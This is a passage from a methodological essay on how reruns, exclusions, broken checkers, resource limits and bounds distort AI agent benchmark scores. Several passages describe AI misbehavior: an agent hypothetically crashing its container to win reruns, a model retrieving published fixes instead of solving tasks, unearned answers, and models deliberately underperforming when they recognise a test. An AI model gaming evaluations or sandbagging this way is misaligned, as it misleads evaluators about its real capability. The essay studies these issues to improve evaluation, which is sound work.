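Failures in the second to sixth rows account for 29% of all attempts, close to the share that Buchanan and colleagues removed. When an agent had more than three valid attempts at a task, Liu and colleagues kept the last three to finish, regardless of score. This prevents cherry-picking, but choosing by start time would be slightly safer. If an evaluator launches five attempts together, the last three to finish are the slowest, and slow attempts may pass less often. For the second version, they fix each replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is.

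### How careless reruns raise the score

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, and the evaluator mistakes a share r of its genuine failures for external ones and reruns each of them once. The first attempt passes with probability p. With probability (1 − p)r it fails and gets a rerun, which passes with probability p. The expected pass rate is therefore

p + (1 − p) × r × p = p + r·p(1 − p)

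At p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the increase is 2.5 points, almost four times the standard error of the mean of five runs with σ = 1.5. More runs reduce the standard error but don't reduce this bias.

Over a whole benchmark, the increase is r times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the within-task variance W from the previous section. Reruns don't raise the score on a task that the model always fails, so the bias comes only from tasks with mixed results. For the agents that averaged 35% with W = 0.1125, mistaking a tenth of failures for external ones adds 1.1 points. If every task had a pass rate of 35%, the same error rate would add 2.3 points.

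Excluding the mislabelled failures is no safer. It gives a pass rate of p / (1 − r(1 − p)), or 52.6% in the first example. Rerunning them until the evaluator accepts a result gives the same pass rate.

The bias can become much larger if the harness reruns attempts automatically. *No Task Fails Every Time* describes a real harness that retried a whole attempt up to five times after any error, with a fresh seed each time, and kept the last. The study calls this "hidden resampling". If half of a model's genuine failures end in an error message, this rule raises a 50% pass rate to nearly 67%. The study's own software now allows only one attempt and checks that the harness still has this setting, so an update can't restore the retries unnoticed.

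An agent could exploit a lenient rerun rule by crashing its container whenever it was about to fail. If the evaluator reran every crash once, a 50% pass rate would become 75%.

Mislabelling biases the score upwards because evaluators usually inspect only failures. Nobody looks for a reason to rerun a pass. If the evaluator applied the same rule to every attempt, and it wrongly flagged a tenth of passes as well as a tenth of failures, the expected pass rate after reruns would be

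p(1 − r) + r × p = p

The mistakes would then require extra attempts but cause no bias. An evaluator can get close to this by labelling attempts from logs that do not show the grade. Some signs, such as an error that ends the attempt early, appear mostly in failures, so hiding the grade reduces the bias but does not remove it. The audit of simulated users avoided a one-sided search by covering every exchange, not only those in failed attempts.

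A rerun should also replace the original attempt, even if the new result is worse. In *Async-RBench*, each planned attempt contributes exactly one valid score, and the evaluators never choose the best of several. Choosing the better of two valid attempts would correspond to r = 1 and add 25 points at p = 0.5.

### How exclusions shift the score

Even perfect labels don't make it safe to drop the external failures and average everything else. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are short, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are long, with a pass rate of 30%. The true mean is 60%. Outages ruin 1% of attempts at short tasks and 30% at long ones, because a longer attempt is more likely to be under way when an outage starts. Pooling the valid attempts gives

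(0.99 × 90% + 0.70 × 30%) / (0.99 + 0.70) = 65%

The score is too high because the exclusions removed mostly hard tasks. Counting the lost attempts as failures gives 55%, which is too low.

Averaging within each task, and then over tasks with equal weight, restores 60%. *Async-RBench* uses this method, which works as long as each task keeps at least one valid attempt. With three attempts per task, about 3% of the long tasks would lose all three, and the evaluator would need to rerun those tasks.

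Dropping every task with a lost attempt is far worse. With five attempts per task, 95% of short tasks but only 17% of long ones would have no lost attempts, and the score would be 81%. Sediqin and colleagues calculated some of their stability figures from the 87 of 108 tasks that completed all five repeats. If long tasks were more likely to be interrupted, those figures mainly reflect the shorter ones.

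The within-task average also assumes that outages hit passing and failing attempts at the same task equally often. This is doubtful when failing attempts take longer. Suppose outages ruin 16% of the long-task attempts that would have passed and 36% of those that would have failed. The overall loss on long tasks is still 30%, but 36% of the valid attempts now pass instead of 30%. Outages striking at a constant rate would cause these losses if failing attempts lasted about 2.6 times as long as passing ones.

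| Treatment of lost attempts | Equal losses | Failing attempts lost more often |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all valid attempts | 65% | 68% |
| Average within each task | 60% | 63% |
| Rerun each lost attempt once, with no further losses | 60% | 62% |
| Count as failures | 55% | 57% |

The true mean is 60% in both columns. Rerunning doesn't fully remove the bias in the second column, because 84% of the lost long-task attempts would have failed, while only 70% of their replacements fail.

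Continuing an interrupted attempt from where it stopped avoids this problem, because the attempt keeps whatever progress or mistakes it had made. The continuation should get only the time the attempt had left, but Liu and colleagues gave continuations a full eight hours. In ten of an earlier set of 91 continuations, the original attempt and the continuation together took more than eight hours, which was longer than the rules allowed.

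If the harness can't resume an attempt, the evaluator can choose which attempts to discard and rerun by their starting time. If each attempt has a two-hour limit, the evaluator reruns every attempt that started during an outage or in the two hours before it, including those that had already passed. Whether an attempt is rerun then depends on when it started, not on how long it took.

Losses that depend on the outcome also occur in practice. Sediqin and colleagues checked whether agents had really computed their answers. They could not reach a verdict for a Gemini model on 28 of 97 tasks, usually because it had saved no output that they could trace. The benchmark had scored 27 of those 28 as failures. They found that the model had not earned its answer on 25.8% of all 97 tasks, or 36.2% of the 69 with a verdict.

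Exclusions can also distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally capable but only one has an unreliable host, pooling the valid attempts in the example makes the model with the unreliable host look five points better. Epoch AI found that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, so this distortion may affect new models most. *Async-RBench* compares two ways of delivering tasks by using only pairs of attempts that are valid in both. Both are then scored on the same mix of tasks, but that mix has fewer long tasks than the full benchmark.

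### What to report

The evaluator should write down the rerun rule before the first run. It should list the causes that justify a rerun, the evidence required for each, the maximum number of reruns, and how to treat runs that end for unexplained reasons. A rule chosen after seeing the scores can favour one model even if each decision looks reasonable.

Counts of failures by cause let readers apply a different rule. For example, a reader who thinks safety stops are external can recalculate the Opus 5.5 score, because Liu and colleagues name the three tasks affected. The counts should be separate for each model, as in the study of consumer agents, which lists reruns and exclusions for each configuration's 882 attempts. If one model needed many more reruns than another, readers have reason to check whether the failures were labeled fairly.

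The report should also give the valid share, the fraction of planned attempts that ended in a result attributable to the model. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports it separately from the score, and it was 100% for all ten configurations. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a valid share of 95.4%. Reruns can bring the valid share back to 100%, as they did for Liu and colleagues, so the report should also give the number of attempts this took.

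The evaluator should report the score both with the lost attempts excluded and with them counted as failures. For a model that passed 70% of the 477 tasks, the two scores would be 70% and 66.8%. The score could not have been lower than 66.8%, but it would have been above 70% if every lost attempt had passed. The valid share is most informative when broken down by type of task. In the example with short and long tasks, it is 84.5% overall, but the long tasks lost almost a third of their attempts.

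## What no estimator can fix: systematic failures

Logs help with failures that leave a trace, but a checker that rejects a correct solution leaves none, because the agent finishes, the grader runs and the harness records an ordinary fail. If this happens in every run, the scores will be too low even though they are complete and consistent.

Suppose the checkers for 20 of a benchmark's 500 tasks reject correct solutions. Model A solves all 20 every time, so it averages 56% despite a true capability of 60%. Model B can't solve those 20 but matches model A's chance of passing each of the other 480, so its true capability is 56%. Both models then have the same chance of passing each task. Means, medians, trimmed means and M-estimators are all calculated from these results, so none of them can distinguish the models, even after a million reruns. Any single estimate for both models will be at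 least 2 percentage points off for one of them.

Random failures that nobody records cause the same problem.

Econometricians call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows. An identification problem remains no matter how large the sample is, and only better data can reduce it.

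### Runs that share a fault

Some faults affect all the runs made on one day, one machine or one host, but not other runs. Each score is then the sum of the true capability, a shift that the whole batch shares, and the run's own variation. Let σ² be the total variance of a score and ρ the fraction of it that comes from the shared shift, which is also the correlation between any two runs in the batch. Adding n scores gives n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

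(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent runs would have a variance of σ²/n, so n correlated runs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten runs are worth 10/3.7, or 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3.

The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a single batch, because a shift that moves all the scores together doesn't change the differences between them. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the shared shift and 1.5 points for each run's own variation, which makes ρ about 0.31. Ten runs on one day will scatter by about 1.5 points, and the usual formula will give a standard error of 0.47 points instead of the actual 1.11.

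Spreading the same ten runs over several days helps a great deal:

| Ten runs on | Standard error | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 2 days, five runs each | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 5 days, two runs each | 0.65 | 7.6 |
| 10 days, one run each | 0.57 | 10 |

The 1-point shift is an assumption. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly in heavy traffic, but Anthropic had not formally measured the effect. Spreading runs over several days averages out only the part of a shift that differs between days. If the server is slow every day, the average loss in pass rate remains.

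### Broken tasks

A defect in the benchmark itself affects every run. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though people and language models had reviewed the benchmark before its release. In 16 of the tasks, the instructions didn't match the checker. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. Eight had environment problems such as too little memory, and some tasks had more than one defect.

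Buchanan and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise in accuracy of over 10 points, but only the agents that benefited most gained that much. According to the Terminal-Bench release notice (2026), the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. In the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues list for the 28 tasks, the average rise across all agents was 13.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to the score on the full benchmark. Most of the change came from five tasks whose checkers had been rejecting valid solutions. Pass rates on those tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. The pass rate fell on ten tasks, in some cases because the repair had removed spurious passes.

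The two weakest of the 19 agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that can't solve a task loses no points when the task's checker is broken. A shared fault can therefore take more points from a strong model than from a weak one, so comparing models on the same faulty benchmark doesn't cancel it. In this case the ranking changed only modestly. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.96, and no agent moved more than three places.

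Defects like these are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judge outcomes. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Enough reruns could make such a difference statistically significant even if it were entirely due to the tests.

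### Memory, time and step limits

Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six settings that differed only in their CPU and memory limits. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it used more than the recommended amount for its task, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

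Fewer crashes explain only part of the difference. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amounts cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt rescued from a crash had passed, less than half of this second gain would be explained. The rest came from agents using approaches that had been impossible under the limits. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the calculation from scratch, which uses far less memory.

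The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between coding agents unless the setups are documented and match.

Time limits can matter even more. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own harness, Codex, outscored the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2, by 20 points. Buchanan and colleagues closed that gap by raising the time limit to 32 times the usual one. The same change shrank the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Both models were slower in Terminus-2 but nearly as capable.

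A higher limit helps only the agents that were reaching the old one. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, capped the amount of text that coding agents could process and then doubled the cap. Agents that started work immediately passed 59.6% of attempts under both caps, while agents that first had to plan without seeing the problem improved from 36.2% to 51.2%. Step limits can matter in the same way. *Coati* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone under the official step limits of the benchmark AndroidWorld, which allow about ten steps for a simple task. Competing agents allow up to roughly 120 steps in their published configurations, and their developers report success rates around 90%. Under the official limits, these agents score far lower, mostly because they run out of steps.

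Whether a limit is a fault or part of the task depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Someone who needs answers within an hour should count a two-hour solution as a failure, but someone who wants to know whether a model can solve the problem at all should not. It is reasonable to use tight limits, which favor efficient agents, or loose ones, which favor agents that make good use of extra resources. But a limit is a fault if the harness enforces something other than what the report states, or if it stops correct solutions because of a momentary peak in memory use. Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory each task's container is guaranteed and a higher level at which the system stops it.

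Benchmark developers set time limits differently. When a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checker needed, which fixes the fault but keeps some time pressure on the agent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, a limit loose enough not to affect the final scores. Its scores therefore depend less on server speed, but an agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs twenty minutes. Reporting scores at two or more time limits would preserve that difference.

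### Passes the model did not earn

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that real projects have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can sometimes find the solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A second model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It found the fix most often on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history.

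Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than one percentage point. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks reversed a ranking. Composer 2.5 had led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3%, but afterwards trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1%.

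Rerunning the tasks in a closed environment corrects the score better than relabelling the suspicious passes. If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a fail, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%. It scored 73.0% in the closed environment, so it could evidently solve on its own roughly three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. The 14-point drop may also include some legitimate passes, because an agent without web access can't read online documentation either. Jain notes that using such resources is part of the task on other benchmarks.

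Robust estimators do not correct spurious passes that an agent gets by looking up the answer. An agent that can do this is likely to do it in every run, so the inflated scores are not outliers.

Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other in the overall score, so a plausible score is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with web access, so if the estimate is right, it passed more than half of the broken tasks.

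A grader that only runs tests can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) therefore separates evidence that a result occurred from evidence about what information the agent used to produce it. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, and its scores would then look like those of a less capable model.

### Bounds in place of a single estimate

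When the data can't determine a single value, they may still rule out many values. With lost attempts, the calculation is simple. If a share m of attempts is lost and the others pass at rate p, the lowest possible pass rate assumes that every lost attempt would have failed, and the highest assumes that every one would have passed:

(1 − m)p ≤ true pass rate ≤ (1 − m)p + m

If 27% of attempts are lost, as in the Terminal-Bench data, and 60% of the rest pass, the true pass rate is between 43.8% and 70.8%. The range is always as wide as the share of attempts lost, so when only a few are lost, it is narrow enough to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues were missing one result out of 1,200 in one experiment, and their conclusions held whether they counted it as a pass or a fail.

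Unrecorded errors are harder to handle because nobody knows which results are wrong. Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995) derives bounds for this case from an upper limit on the share of erroneous data. Suppose a model passes 56.4% of attempts, and an unrecorded fault forced at most 10% of them to fail. If the fault is independent of whether the model would have passed, all the passes come from the unaffected attempts, which are at least 90% of the total, so the true pass rate is at most 56.4/0.9, or 62.7%. If the fault can depend on that, all the affected attempts might otherwise have passed, and the limit is 56.4 + 10, or 66.4%.

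The higher limit is the right one for a checker that rejects valid solutions, because such a checker changes only results that should have been passes. The lower limit suits outages that strike at random. If the fault can also turn fails into passes, the lower end of each range drops too:

| | Errors only cause fails | Errors can also cause passes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors ignore the outcome | 56.4% to 62.7% | 51.6% to 62.7% |
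| Errors can depend on the outcome | 56.4% to 66.4% | 46.4% to 66.4% |

These are the ranges that would remain after unlimited reruns. With a limited number, chance error widens them at both ends.

An earlier version of the work, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), applies the same method to US household incomes in 1989. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. If non-response was unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. Without that assumption, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%.

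Horowitz and Manski use these results to criticise robust estimation. Nobody can say how far off a robust estimate is without an upper limit on the share of bad data. If there is such a limit, one can report the bounds, and they argue that the single estimate then adds nothing. The criticism applies fully to individual passes and fails, but less to outages that ruin whole runs, because the bounds there are only a fraction of a point apart.

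Bounds can be too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later played it down because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. A range of 43.8% to 70.8% can't separate most pairs of current models.

Additional assumptions narrow the range, but the result is only as credible as those assumptions. An evaluator might assume that the lost attempts would have passed no more often than the others, which lowers the upper end from 70.8% to 60%. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for this assumption when the cause is a memory limit, since most of those crashed attempts were on course to fail, but none when the cause is an expired access key.

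Checking a sample of verdicts can narrow the range more reliably. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts to be wrong. In 10.7% of the 150, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. If the same shares applied to a model with a pass rate of 56.4%, counting the rejected successes would raise the rate to 61.1%. If the model could also have passed all the broken tasks after a repair, the rate would be 63.1%. But the error rate ranged from zero on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others, so each benchmark needs its own audit. The study looked only at failures, so it couldn't find spurious passes.

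Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, checked passes as well as failures. For each result, they asked whether the saved records prove that the agent achieved the outcome, prove that it did not, or do neither. Their lower bound counts only the proven successes, and their upper bound adds the undecided results.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Bounds from the records | Undecided |
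|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide partly because the records often lacked the phone's final state, which left half of the results undecidable. Saving that state would narrow the range without changing the tasks. The sample was also small, with 41 cases, so the wide range doesn't mean that the reported score is wrong. The tau3-retail result is more worrying because its reported score is 6 points above the highest score consistent with the records. The reported scores for AgentDojo and MiniWoB also exceed their upper bounds, but by less than a point.

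### Controls and deliberate variation

Running a known-correct solution through the harness is the simplest way to find a fault that doesn't show in the scores. If that solution fails, the model isn't the cause. Buchanan and colleagues routinely rebuild each task's environment and run its reference solution, which catches tasks that have stopped working because an outside package or website changed. This is less useful for finding checkers that are too narrow, because a checker can accept the reference solution and reject every other valid one, so running several different correct solutions is a stronger test.

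Evaluators can also use known-correct solutions to estimate the rate of scattered failures. If an evaluator mixes 100 of these controls into ten runs and six fail, the estimated rate of external failures is 6%, and a score of 56.4% corresponds to a true capability of 56.4/0.94, or 60%. With only 100 controls, the failure rate could be from about 2% to 13%, which puts the corrected score between 58% and 65%, so a useful correction takes several hundred controls. The correction also assumes that the controls are as exposed to failure as the agent is. A reference solution that finishes in a minute will miss most of the outages that interrupt a two-hour attempt, and it never calls the model's host, so failures there don't affect it.

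To detect spurious passes, the evaluator needs a control that should always fail, such as an agent that does nothing. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang points out that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Any score on those tasks is hard to interpret without that figure.

Controls can't cover every part of a setup, so it also helps to change the setup on purpose. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports the scores of several models on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks in two environments, a phone emulator and a Docker container. Two of the models each passed 56 tasks in the emulator, but in Docker one passed 63 and the other 27. Chance could explain the rise to 63, but the fall to 27 is about four times the standard error of such a difference. The models were therefore tied in the emulator and 31 percentage points apart in Docker. More reruns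 in only one of the environments would have reinforced the result found there, without revealing that it depended on the environment.

Evaluators can vary machines, days and hosting companies in the same way. Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days. If every hosting company is tested on every day, the evaluator can also estimate how much each factor matters. When comparing two models, it is best to run both under each set of conditions. In the earlier example with a 1-point daily shift, ten runs of one model on Monday and ten of another on Tuesday give a difference with a standard error of 1.6 points. Running both on the same day reduces the standard error to 0.7 points if the shift affects both models equally.

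In measurement science, an interlaboratory study has several laboratories measure the same material by the same written method. The international standard ISO 5725 distinguishes repeatability, the spread of results within one laboratory under unchanged conditions, from reproducibility, the spread across laboratories. Reruns by one evaluator measure only repeatability. Suppose five evaluators test the same model and get averages of 56.1, 57.0, 60.2, 60.8 and 61.4, each with a standard error of 0.5. The averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, nearly five times what chance variation between runs would produce. The evaluators' setups must differ in some way that affects the score, and none of them could have discovered this alone.

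Robust estimators become useful again when combining results from many evaluators. If a misconfigured server lowers the scores on all of one evaluator's runs, the fault is systematic within those runs, but it produces only one outlier among the evaluators' results, which a median can tolerate. Organisers of laboratory comparisons use robust averages for this purpose, including one based on Huber's method.

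Results from several evaluators can also narrow the bounds. In Manski's terms, if two groups share a true value, that value must lie in both ranges. Suppose one evaluator loses 27% of attempts and gets a range of 43.8% to 70.8%. Another loses 10%, finds a pass rate of 68% among the rest, and gets a range of 61.2% to 71.2%. If both measured the same capability and chance error is small, the true value is between 61.2% and 70.8%. If the ranges did not overlap, the evaluators would know that their setups differed or that one had made an error.

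These methods fail if every evaluator uses the same faulty checker, because their results will agree and still be wrong. Someone has to find and repair the task. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate whether a repair requires new runs. The first number changes when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and evaluators must then run the agents again. The second changes when only the checkers change, so evaluators can regrade the work they have saved.
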